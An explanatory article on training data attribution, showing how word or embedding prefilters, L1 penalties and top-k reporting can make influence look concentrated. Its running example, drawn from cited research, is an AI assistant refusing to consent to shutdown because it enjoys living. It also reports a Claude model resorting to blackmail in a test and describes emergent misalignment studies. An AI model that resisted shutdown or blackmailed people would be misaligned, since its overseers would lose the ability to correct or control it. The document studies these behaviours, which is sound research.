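# How candidate filtering, L1 penalties and top-k reporting can make training data influence look concentrated

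## What does it mean to say that a few training documents carry most of the influence?

Training data attribution estimates how much each example in a model's training data contributed to something the model does. An example may be a photograph, a sentence or a whole web page, and the behavior may be a single answer or a tendency across thousands of prompts. Attribution studies often report that influence is concentrated, meaning that a few examples account for most of the effect. Influence is diffuse when a very large number of examples each contribute a little.

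The difference matters in practice for language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined a reply in which an AI assistant, asked by a user to consent to being shut down, refuses and says that it enjoys living and learning. They searched pretraining text, the general text from which a language model first learns, for the sequences that most raised the probability of that reply. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top result was a science fiction passage in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. If a handful of such passages produced the refusal, a developer could find and delete them, but searching for individual sources would be pointless if the refusal drew on millions of stories, forum posts and essays.

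Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has leaned towards the second picture in a related case, attributing a model's behaviour to a whole genre of writing. Its researchers blamed Claude's use of blackmail in a test on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company added that its later training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

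In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, once on ordinary web text and once after a blocklist had removed discussion of AI, which made up 9.30 percent of the pretraining data. On questions that offer a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, filtering reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent. The removed text therefore had an influence, but the experiment doesn't show whether that influence was spread across many documents, because a thousand especially potent ones within the 9.30 percent could have produced the same result.

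### The counterfactual behind a score

An influence score is an estimate of a counterfactual: what would change if this document were absent from training? In symbols, for a document z, a training set D and a measured output f,

influence of z = E[f after training on D] − E[f after training on D without z].

The E stands for an average over the randomness of training, since two runs on identical data can give different models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that such a definition is incomplete until it specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the document, and the training process that follows. In a small image classifier for which they could compute the answers exactly, the ranking of training images changed when they measured the classifier's raw output for a label instead of its loss (the error that training minimises). It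 also changed when they removed an image instead of giving it extra weight. Anyone who claims that few documents matter therefore always needs to specify which behaviour they matter to and under which change.

Leaving out one document at a time also has weaknesses. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that the result is highly sensitive to chance variation between training runs and can miss the effects of groups of documents. Suppose a corpus holds two copies of the same passage. Deleting either copy changes almost nothing because the other remains, so both score near zero even if the passage matters a great deal.

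### Two ways to estimate it

Retraining a language model once per document is out of the question. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, replace the retraining with calculus. The idea is to give one document a tiny amount of extra weight in training and work out how far the finished parameters, θ, would shift. Grosse and colleagues take f to be the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, and the score is

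I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z, θ) is the training gradient, the direction in parameter space that most increases the loss on document z. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters the opposite way. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parameter shift in directions that the rest of the corpus constrains tightly and enlarges it in directions that the corpus barely constrains. The query is the prompt and completion whose sources the researcher wants to find, and ∇f(θ) is the query gradient, the direction that makes the completion more likely.

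Suppose a model has a single parameter, with a query gradient of 2, a curvature of 4 and a training gradient of −3. The score is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5, and its positive sign means that more weight on the document makes the answer more likely. If the curvature were 40, the score would be 0.15. The same score also gives the effect of removing the document, with the sign reversed.

In large networks, H may have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues replace it with a related matrix and add a small constant to each diagonal entry. The resulting scores describe a more local change than full retraining would cause.

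The other family of methods retrains the model many times. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. For every test image, they recorded how strongly each classifier preferred the correct label. Each training image was present in about half of the runs, so the simplest estimate of its influence is the average preference in runs with the image minus the average in runs without it. Ilyas and colleagues instead fitted a regression with a penalty that favours weights of zero.

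A machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 classifiers a day, so training 300,000 takes about a week. That is practical for small image models, but pretraining a language model even once takes a lot of compute, as Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Studies of large language models have therefore relied mostly on gradients.

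Either way, the method assigns one number to every training example, and *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that does this. The paper also notes that the vast majority of methods treat a group's influence as the sum of its members' scores. This assumption is convenient but, as the duplicated passage shows, sometimes false.

### From corpus to published list

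Five stages separate the training data from a statement about concentration. The method can produce concentration as a by-product at three of them: the choice of candidates, the post-processing and the report.

1. Choose the corpus. Ideally this is the data that trained the model. Where developers have not published it, researchers use a substitute, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* with one million documents from an open web corpus.
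2. Choose the candidates, the documents that will get a score. Sindlinger and colleagues drew millions of sentences at random, which keeps the mix of strong and weak documents roughly intact but can miss rare strong ones. A prefilter, such as a BM25 search for documents that share words with the query, changes the mix. Documents outside the candidate set have no score, and it is easy to mistake them for documents with no influence.
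3. Score the candidates, with an influence function or by retraining.
4. Post-process the scores. Park and colleagues move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the small ones to exactly zero. In the regression of Ilyas and colleagues the penalty has a similar effect during the fitting itself, so scoring and post-processing merge into one step.
5. Report. Authors usually print or analyse the k highest-scoring documents, a top-k report. Ten documents on a page look like a concentrated source whatever lies below them in the ranking.

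### Three claims under one name

"Concentrated" can refer to at least three claims. The sparsity claim is that few scores differ from zero, the share claim is that the top scores make up a large part of the total, and the removal claim is that taking out a few documents changes the model's answer. Authors do not always distinguish these claims. Grosse and colleagues call their distribution of influence "highly sparse" and also write that influence is "spread over many sequences rather than concentrated in a handful". Both statements can be true, because the first is based on how much of the total influence the top sequences hold, and the second on how little any one sequence adds to the probability of the answer.

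A corpus of ten documents is enough to show how the claims differ. The measured output is the log-probability of refusing shutdown minus the log-probability of agreeing, so the model refuses whenever this margin is above zero. The margin is in nats, and adding one nat to a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.72. We assume that the margin equals a starting value, which is what it would be without the ten documents, plus the sum of the ten scores. In each corpus below, the scores add up to 1.00.

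| Corpus | Ten scores | Starting value | Non-zero scores | Share held by top two | Margin before and after removing two top documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, eight of 0 | 2.00 | 2 | 100% | 3.00, then 2.00: still refuses |
| B | 0.46, 0.46, eight of 0.01 | −0.50 | 10 | 92% | 0.50, then −0.42: now agrees |
| C | ten of 0.10 | −0.85 | 10 | 20% | 0.15, then −0.05: now agrees |

In corpus A, only two documents have non-zero influence scores, yet deleting both doesn't change the answer. In corpus B, two documents hold most of the total influence, although no score is zero. In corpus C, influence is spread almost evenly, yet deleting any two documents flips the answer because the model was already close to changing it. Sparsity implies that a few documents hold a large share of the total, because when only two scores are non-zero, those two make up all of it. But a large share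 doesn't imply sparsity, and neither one determines whether removing documents will change the answer.

Ilyas and colleagues found that for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4 percent of the training set, was enough to make the classifier get the image wrong. This is strong evidence that many of the predictions are fragile, but it does not show on its own whether the removed images held most of the influence or the prediction was already near the decision boundary.

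Highly ranked documents can also fail to produce the expected effect when a model is trained on them. Vetter and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. They identified internal features that can push a model into such behaviour and ranked their million web documents by how strongly each one activated those features. Further training on the retrieved documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on machine-written question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. The ranking used activations instead of influence scores, so the study does not directly test the methods above. Still, it is a good reason to check a ranking against a trained model before treating the top documents as causes.

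### What a full scan costs

Researchers use prefilters because scoring every document in the corpus would take too much compute. Scoring a document requires its training gradient, which takes a forward and a backward pass through the model. Pretraining consists of those same passes followed by parameter updates, so computing gradients for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining on it. Grosse and colleagues put the cost in the millions of dollars for the models of 2023. A simple implementation repeats this computation for every query. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so nobody can store one for each of several hundred million documents.

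Two methods let many queries share the work of computing training gradients. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients until hundreds fitted in memory, then compared each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. This let them scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences in most of their experiments, still only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. Chang and colleagues instead compressed the training gradients, using a random projection to 65,536 numbers per example, and stored the results for reuse in all later queries. For their model of 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 365 million examples, this reduced storage from roughly 3 quintillion numbers to about 24 trillion. They searched all 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with no prefilter.

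So a full scan is possible, but it still requires the first pass, and the computation for that pass grows in proportion to the size of both the model and the corpus. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, still describe computing and comparing per-example gradients as a major computational burden in attribution. Their software can handle models of 110 billion parameters on four GPUs, though each of their speed tests covered just 512 training sequences. Even Sindlinger and colleagues, working with models no larger than GPT-2 medium, found that scoring their full corpus would take too much computation. Most studies score only part of the data, so researchers have to choose which part. A random sample may need millions of documents to include a few relevant ones, while a word search can cut the candidates for a query to 10,000 before any training gradients are computed.

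## How can scoring only documents that share words with the query create concentration?

Scoring only documents that share words with the query can make influence look concentrated in two ways. It drops most of the weakly influential documents from the total, so the strong ones make up a larger share of what is left. It also favours documents that use the query's vocabulary, so the results look as if they come from one narrow, coherent source.

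### How the word search ranks documents

Grosse and colleagues built their filter on TF-IDF, a classical search technique whose name stands for term frequency and inverse document frequency. In its simplest form, TF-IDF counts how often a query word occurs in a document and multiplies the count by a weight (the IDF) that is high for rare words and low for common ones. BM25 refines the count. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, use a common version:

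BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) · n / (n + k₁(1 − b + b·L/L̄)).

The sum runs over the words t of the query Q. Here n is the number of times t occurs in document D, L is the length of D, L̄ is the average document length in the corpus, and k₁ and b are constants that the user sets. With k₁ = 1.5 and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word adds 0.40 of its IDF weight to the score, two add 0.57 and ten add 0.87, so each further occurrence adds less.

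Grosse and colleagues simplified this further. For a corpus of C documents, of which c(t) contain the token t, they computed

IDF(t) = log[(C − c(t) + 0.5) / (c(t) + 0.5) + 1]

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) · (k₁ + 1)·e(t, D) / (k₁ + e(t, D)),

where e(t, D) is 1 if the document contains the token and 0 if it doesn't. They set k₁ to 1.5, but the value makes no difference: the fraction is 2.5/2.5 = 1 for a token that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The score is therefore just the sum of the IDF weights of the query tokens that occur anywhere in the document. (The paper describes the sum as running over the candidate document's tokens, but then the query would not enter the formula at all, so it presumably runs over the query's.)

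For each query, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences, computed training gradients and influence scores for only those sequences, and ranked them by influence.

Suppose the formula scores two short documents against the query "I do not consent to being shut down", using a corpus of one million documents and made-up counts for each word. Document A uses most of the query's words but is about a mine: "The council did not consent to the mine being shut down." Document B makes the query's point in mostly different words: "Please leave me running, the robot begged. I want to live."

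| Query word | Documents containing it | IDF | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consent | 10,000 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| shut | 20,000 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| being | 200,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| down | 200,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| do | 400,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 500,000 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| not | 500,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| to | 900,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Score** | | | **12.5** | **0.8** |

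Document B would not get an influence score, because the 10,000 documents that contain "consent" each score at least 4.6 on word overlap and are enough to fill the candidate set. A contract or a medical form containing the word would be selected ahead of the document about the robot. The sequences in the actual study were 512 tokens long, so nearly all of them would contain words like "to" and "not", and the ranking would depend mostly on the rare words.

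### How the total shrinks

Now suppose the filter works perfectly. In a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 100 lexical matches have an influence of 0.01 each, and the remaining 999,900 documents have 0.00001 each. The matches add up to 1.00 and the rest to 9.999, so the matches hold 1.00/10.999, or 9.1 percent, of the influence, and most of it comes from documents that are each a thousand times weaker than a match.

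A study that scores only the 10,000 best matches keeps all 100 strong documents and 9,900 of the weak ones. The weak ones add up to 0.099, so the strong ones hold 1.00/1.099, or 91 percent, of the total score. The model and its training haven't changed, but leaving out the other 990,000 documents has the same effect as scoring each of them zero, and together they held 90 percent of the influence.

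The result also depends on how many documents the filter keeps and which statistic the study reports. The last column of the table gives the share held by the top 1 percent of scored documents, a common way to summarise concentration.

| Documents scored | Total influence | Held by the 100 strong documents | Held by the top 1% of scored documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10.999 | 9.1% | 10.0% |
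| 100,000 | 1.999 | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.099 | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| 100 | 1.000 | 100% | 1.0% |

In the bottom row, the filter keeps only the strong documents. They are all equally strong, so the top 1 percent is a single document with 1 percent of the influence, and a reader would conclude that influence is spread evenly. A filter can therefore raise or lower the top-1-percent figure, which goes up while the filter is mostly removing weak documents and comes down once few weak ones remain.

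The distortion arises because the filter is more likely to keep influential documents than others. A random sample of 10,000 would contain one strong document on average. If it contained one, that document would hold 9.1 percent of the sampled influence, the same share the 100 strong documents hold in the full corpus. The share would be 17 percent with two strong documents and zero with none, so random sampling makes the estimate noisy without systematically raising or lowering it.

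An imperfect filter can also mislead. If it found only 50 of the 100 strong documents, those 50 would hold 83 percent of the scored influence but 4.5 percent of the real total. Improving the filter until it found all 100 would raise the scored share to 91 percent, making influence look even more concentrated by this measure.

The sparsity claim has the same problem as the share claim, since anyone who assumes that unscored documents have no influence will count at least 99 percent of this corpus as irrelevant. A removal claim is safer. If researchers delete the retrieved documents, retrain the model and find that its answer changes, that result doesn't depend on the total. Grosse and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their concentration figures from an unfiltered scan.

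### Which documents survive

The filter also affects what the surviving documents are about, and this effect depends on the size of the model. For the smallest model Grosse and colleagues studied (810 million parameters), all of the 20 most influential sequences for the shutdown query shared short strings of tokens with it but had little else in common with it. For example, the assistant in the query says it would prefer to continue existing, and one of the sequences was a news article about an Israeli coalition government with "no right to continue existing". A word search would be good at finding such sequences.

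For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequences shared few tokens with the query but resembled it in theme. Besides the Hal passage, they included a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. In larger models, a sequence's influence also depended less on its language, and a translation of a relevant passage shares hardly any tokens with the original. So the same filter is likely to miss more as models grow, and comparing filtered results across model sizes could make the larger models look more dependent on wording than they are.

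Some abstractly related text still passes the filter. When Grosse and colleagues searched filtered data for the 52 billion parameter model, the top result was a monologue in which the brain, stomach and bowels of a chronically ill person argue about getting through the day. Its theme of struggling to go on loosely fits the query, but it also contains "living", "down" and "shut" (in "shut up"), which all occur in the query. These shared words may be how it reached the candidate set.

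Grosse and colleagues warn that "the filtering step significantly biases the results" and would hide some of the most interesting patterns, where a model generalises between texts that share few words. They add that if two queries produce different lists of influential sequences, the model may have drawn on different sources, or the word search may have matched different documents.

As an example of the second kind, suppose that a model gives the same refusal in two wordings, "I do not consent to being shut down" and "Please leave me running", and that both depend on the same thousand stories about robots. A filter based on shared words would select texts about consent and closures for the first wording, and texts about running, many of them about sport, for the second. The two published lists would have almost nothing in common, and a reader might conclude that each refusal has its own small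 source.

Word searches also return documents that share words with the query but are unrelated to it. For a query about opening locked doors, Anders and colleagues found that BM25's third-ranked document was about Scrum, a project management method. An influence method ranked it 9,772nd of 100,000. Such documents take up places in the candidate set but receive low influence scores, which makes the few relevant documents stand out even more.

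### The case for filtering

The main argument for a prefilter is that it reduces the computation needed. Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 GPUs to compute the influence of 100,000 documents on a single prompt, for a model of about one billion parameters. They estimate that 1,000 prompts and one billion documents would take around 20 days on 1,024 newer GPUs.

Filtering is also an efficient way to find influential text. Grosse and colleagues estimated how many unfiltered sequences they would have to scan to find ten as influential as the top ten from a filtered set. For most queries, it was about 5 million. The estimate relies on a curve fitted to the scores, but if it is roughly right, highly influential sequences are about 500 times as dense in the filtered set as in the corpus. That higher density makes the filter useful, but it also makes a share computed within the filtered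 set misleading.

There is a theoretical reason to expect relevant text to share words with the query. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) works out the influence between two documents for a bag-of-words model, which learns only how frequent each word is and ignores word order. In such a model, the training gradient compares the word frequencies in a document with those the model predicts, and the Hessian is close to a list of the words' probabilities. Multiplying by its inverse therefore means dividing by those probabilities, which gives

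influence between d₁ and d₂ ≈ Σ TF(t, d₁) · TF(t, d₂) / p(t),

where TF(t, d) is the fraction of document d made up of word t, and p(t) is the word's overall probability. Up to a scaling factor, this is a form of TF-IDF similarity. Suppose that "consent" makes up 1 percent of both documents and 0.01 percent of all text. It contributes 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 1. The word "to", at 3 percent everywhere, contributes only 0.03. Rare shared words dominate the influence score for the same reason that they dominate the search score, and for this model a word search would be nearly as good as computing influence.

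Unlike bag-of-words models, language models use word order. Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence had significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion, and that influence fell to almost zero when the order was reversed. Their filter gives both orders the same score. The derivation shows why a word search is a sensible first guess, but it can't be used to estimate how much a large model learns from texts that share no rare words with the query.

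Experiments on facts give stronger evidence. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented the test material so that only known documents could have taught it to the model. In one task, they trained a language model on made-up functions that each return a constant value, then asked about each function in a format the training documents never used. They also added distractors, which copied the format of the question but described a different function.

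BM25 performed well throughout. A made-up function name occurs in very few documents, so its IDF weight exceeds the combined weight of the ordinary words that a distractor shares with the question. Several gradient-based methods did much worse, and the distractors reduced the recall of Park and colleagues' TRAK method to nearly zero. For questions that contain a rare name, a word search may therefore identify the source better than the influence score computed after it.

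It is less clear how far this result extends. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *DATE-LM* that earlier tests of fact tracing were biased towards methods that detect shared words. They paraphrased some of the text in their own benchmark to reduce the overlap. Yu and colleagues note that BM25 trails influence functions on that benchmark, and they describe BM25's strong results in their own tests as a reason to build datasets in which shared wording is not a shortcut.

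A model usually learns where someone was born from a text that names both the person and the place, but the texts that taught it to resist being shut down need not contain any particular word. A word filter's good results on facts are therefore weak evidence that it finds the right documents for broad traits such as resisting shutdown.

### Filters in recent studies

One response is to search by meaning instead of by words. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace fine-tuned models' answers to pretraining data. They convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compute influence only for the query's nearest neighbours. They preferred this to TF-IDF because they expected documents similar in meaning to the query to be more relevant and easier to interpret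 than documents that share its words.

An embedding search could well retrieve document B, the one with the robot, so it reduces the bias towards shared vocabulary. But the total still shrinks, because documents far from the query in meaning go unscored, however many there are and however much they contribute together.

A case study by Bao and colleagues shows how any such filter can make results look better than they are. They asked a model with three billion parameters where fortune cookies originated, and it answered China. The most influential article, from the Wikipedia part of the pretraining data, says that the cookies are not a tradition in China and that people made a very similar one in Kyoto in the 19th century. They point out that the article is highly relevant to the topic, although the model's answer is wrong. But the filter had already restricted the candidates to texts close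 to the question in meaning, so almost any top-ranked text would have been relevant. The result is poor evidence that the model's answer came from this article, or from any small group of articles about fortune cookies.

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) use the narrowest recent filter in *Select or Project?*. They paraphrased 988 training examples and tested whether comparing gradients could match each paraphrase to its original. They compared each paraphrase with only the five examples that BM25 ranked highest, which cut the number of comparisons by more than 99 percent. This is reasonable for their purpose, because the original is always among the five and they make no claim about the rest of the data. But a share of influence computed from five candidates would mean very little, because the top one would hold 20 percent even if all five mattered equally.

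Anders and colleagues propose a two-step search as a general tool, in which BM25 chooses the candidates and an influence method reorders them. They have in mind systems like OLMoTrace, which currently uses text matching alone to link an open language model's output to its several trillion tokens of training data. Reordering would probably improve the top of such a list, but it cannot recover a document that BM25 left out. The user would see a short list of influential documents with no indication of how much influence lay outside it.

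Retraining tests more directly whether retrieved documents account for a behaviour. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took a saved copy of a partly trained model and searched the next batch of its training data for documents related to a set of test questions. For facts such as the capital of France, they looked for documents containing both "France" and "Paris", and for more complex questions they used information retrieval methods. They then altered the matching documents and repeated that part of the training. They found that existing ways of identifying relevant documents do not fully explain a model's abilities and biases. Some of what remains unexplained may come from text the model was trained on before the copy was saved, which the experiment left unchanged. The rest would have to come from documents in the same batch that the search did not retrieve.

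## How much influence do filters leave out?

To measure what a filter leaves out, researchers have to score every training example, which is the computation the filter is meant to avoid. They then identify the most influential examples and calculate the fraction that the filter would have kept, which is its recall. Scoring all of the pretraining data usually takes too much compute, so the direct measurements come from small datasets.

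### Recall against a full scan

*FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) measured recall on MultiNLI, a dataset of about 390,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model was a version of BERT, an early language model, with 14.7 million trainable parameters, and a full search for the training examples that influenced one prediction took more than two hours. The filter compares the model's final internal representations of the examples, which are lists of numbers, rather than their shared words, and keeps the k training examples closest to the test example.

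The filter kept close to 60 percent of the most influential examples with 50,000 candidates, but only 20 percent with 5,000. A random choice would have kept far fewer, about 15 and 1.5 percent. The fastest configuration in the paper uses only 1,000 candidates, which are a subset of the 5,000, so it can't keep more than 20 percent.

The filter also tended to miss more of the examples that favoured the model's answer than of those that pushed against it, whether that answer was right or wrong. Investigators usually want the examples that favoured the answer.

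Anders and colleagues made a similar measurement for BM25. They scored 100,000 documents against 100 prompts, using six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. For OLMo2-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, BM25's top 100 documents included only 11 percent of the 100 most influential ones. Its top 1,000 included 28 percent, and its top 20,000 about 65 percent. A researcher who kept the fifth of the documents that BM25 ranked highest would therefore still lose about a third of the most influential ones.

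Recall can be turned into an estimate of how much a filter exaggerates concentration. Suppose the top examples hold a share s of all influence, and the filter keeps a fraction r of them and a fraction q of everything else. Among the candidates, their share becomes

s′ = r·s / (r·s + q·(1 − s)), or equivalently s′/(1 − s′) = (r/q) · s/(1 − s).

The filter multiplies the odds by r/q, which is roughly its advantage over a random choice. The last column of the table applies this to a made-up case in which the top examples hold 30 percent of the influence and the filter keeps the remaining examples at the random rate.

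| Filter | Candidates | Recall of top examples | Recall of a random choice | A true share of 30% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (Guo and colleagues) | 50,000 of 390,000 | about 60% | about 15% | 63% |
| Nearest neighbours (Guo and colleagues) | 5,000 of 390,000 | 20% | about 1.5% | 85% |
| BM25 (Anders and colleagues) | 20,000 of 100,000 | about 65% | 20% | 58% |
| BM25 (Anders and colleagues) | 1,000 of 100,000 | 28% | 1% | 92% |

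The BM25 figures probably understate the filter's true recall, because the influence scores used as the reference are estimates. When Anders and colleagues used a cruder estimator that leaves out the Hessian, the overlap between the two top-100 lists fell from 11 percent to 1 percent. If better estimates agree more with BM25, some of the remaining disagreement may come from error in the influence scores. Agreement also varied widely around the average, from almost complete for some prompts to none for others.

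### Scanning without a filter

Grosse and colleagues avoid the filter with a method they call query batching, which keeps the compressed gradients of many queries in memory so that one pass over the data can serve all of them.

Uncompressed query gradients would be far too large for this. For a weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 40,000 columns, the query gradient has 400 million entries. Grosse and colleagues replace it with a rank-32 approximation, a sum of 32 terms that are each the product of one column of numbers and one row:

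Q ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u₃₂v₃₂ᵀ.

This takes 32 × (10,000 + 40,000) = 1.6 million numbers, or 250 times fewer. For a training gradient G, the matrix's contribution to the influence score is the sum of the 32 values uₖᵀGvₖ, up to sign.

The compression works because each token in the query contributes one column-times-row term to the gradient, so a query of 100 tokens has a gradient of rank 100 at most. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian can raise the rank, but in tests on the 52 billion parameter model, the compressed gradients gave almost the same scores as the full ones.

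Batching 100 queries into one pass over 10 million sequences takes 10 million gradient computations instead of a billion. The word filter, with 10,000 candidates per query, would need at most one million. Batching still takes more computation than filtering, and it doesn't reduce the computation for a single query.

Their scans also give a rough idea of how much the word filter missed. Grosse and colleagues estimated that for most queries, it would take about 5 million unfiltered sequences to match the filter's top ten, which means sequences that influential occur about twice per million. Suppose the filter had searched a corpus of 200 million sequences, or roughly 100 billion tokens. The corpus would contain about 400 sequences that influential, and the filter would have found ten of them, a recall of 2.5 percent. The true figure depends on the size of the corpus and on the query, since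 the number of sequences to scan varied a lot between queries. But a filter can evidently return ten highly influential sequences while missing nearly all the others that are just as influential.

By the same arithmetic, an unfiltered scan of 10 million sequences would find about 20 of the 400, so it misses nearly as much. But it misses strong and weak sequences at the same rate (r equals q in the formula above), so it doesn't exaggerate concentration.

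### From shared words to shared themes

The measured recall figures come from small models. In a larger model, the most influential text can share fewer words with the query, as with the shutdown query, so a word filter may miss more there. Another example is Grosse and colleagues' trade query, in which a user tells an AI assistant that it has separate helpfulness and harmlessness modules. The helpfulness module offers to let the harmlessness module have its turn next time if it can give one very helpful but slightly harmful answer now. The assistant refuses, partly because such trades would encourage "a race to the bottom".

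For the 810-million-parameter model, the influential sequence shown is a comment about parody and misinformation that happens to contain the phrase "a race to the bottom". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence is about how to design an AI agent's objectives so that it does no damage while exploring, with a cleaning robot as the example. This sequence is about the same problem of keeping an AI system both useful and safe, though it has nothing to do with modules or deals.

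The table compares this query with two others from Grosse and colleagues. Each score is the estimated change, in nats, in the log-probability of the whole answer if one copy of the sequence were added to the training data.

| Query | Influential sequence, 810 million parameters | Score | Influential sequence, 52 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between modules | Comment on parody containing "a race to the bottom" | 0.681 | Article on safe objectives for AI agents | 0.126 |
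| Joke answer naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister and Nickelback as the official band | Post about remixing a Nickelback song | 2.570 | Satire about Brexit on a Scottish island | 0.096 |
| Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index | Textbook passage on inflation | 0.122 | Economics study text on inflation and GDP | 0.055 |

A search for "Nickelback" would find the remix post but not the satire. For this query, the smaller model's top 50 sequences all contained keywords from the text, while the larger model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news articles and parodies.

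The scores of these sequences are also lower in the larger model, by a factor of 2 to 27. If no single sequence contributes much, more of them must contribute to the answer, and a filter that drops most weak contributors would remove a larger share of the total influence. This evidence is only suggestive, because the examples were chosen for illustration and scores from different models may not be on quite the same scale. Each model has its own damping constant (the small number added to the diagonal of the Hessian).

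Translated queries provide a cleaner test. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for two queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size. A BM25 search with a Korean query would give most English documents a score of zero.

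Sindlinger and colleagues found a related pattern in much smaller models, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They looked for the sentences that influence a model's preference for "The boy hurt himself" over "The boy hurt herself". BM25 found sentences with the right construction every time, because it can match words like "himself". The influence functions found fewer such sentences for the models trained on more text. Many of the other highly ranked sentences had a related structure, as in "The boy hurt his knee". A filter for reflexive pronouns would exclude them.

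### Text that states a fact and text that moves the model

The inflation query is an exception to the shift towards themes. For simple factual questions, the top 100 sequences often contained the information needed for the answer, at every model size. The largest unfiltered search was also for facts.

Chang and colleagues ran that search over all 160 billion tokens of a model's training corpus, using a method they call TrackStar. They tested it on 5,415 factual queries, such as which country a college is in, and compared the results with BM25's in two ways.

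The first comparison measured how well each method found passages that state a given fact, as judged by a separate language model. BM25 placed such a passage in its top ten for 84.5 percent of the facts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5 percent. Mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact, was 0.687 for BM25 and 0.338 for TrackStar.

In the second comparison, which they call a tail-patch test, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Passages from TrackStar raised that probability by 2.11 percentage points on average, and passages from BM25 raised it by 0.83.

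BM25 choosing the wrong passages doesn't fully explain the gap. In a smaller test with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the researchers knew which sentences stated each fact. Training on those sentences raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices. Some of the influential passages supported an answer without stating it. For the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), it was the biography of a professor also called Alemayehu, so the model may have been predicting the city from the name.

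Sindlinger and colleagues found something similar in a model trained on Wikipedia. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66 percent mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, for example Paris but not France, and 19 percent mentioned both. A filter that required both entities would have removed most of these sentences.

The tail-patch test somewhat favours TrackStar, because TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients in the finished model and the test takes a gradient step from the same model. A passage from which the model learned a fact early in training may have little effect by the end, because the model already predicts the fact well. Chang and colleagues suggest this saturation may explain why very common facts had fewer fact-stating passages in their top ten. The comparison also covers only the first ten results. A BM25 filter that keeps 10,000 candidates might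 well include many of TrackStar's choices, so the figures don't measure BM25's recall as a prefilter.

### Do the two trends with scale conflict?

Chang and colleagues also compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. As models grew and trained on more text, TrackStar's top results became more likely to state the fact in the query. Such passages usually contain the names in the query, so influence seems to shift towards text that shares words with it, whereas Grosse and colleagues found a shift away from such text.

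The two findings are compatible if larger models draw more on relevant text of every kind. Text relevant to a fact usually names the people and places involved, but text relevant to a refusal or a joke may share no distinctive word with it. On this reading, the smaller model's reliance on "a race to the bottom" and a weak model's reliance on half of someone's name are the same kind of shallow match, which should become rarer with scale. As models grow, a word filter would then miss less influence for facts and more for behaviours.

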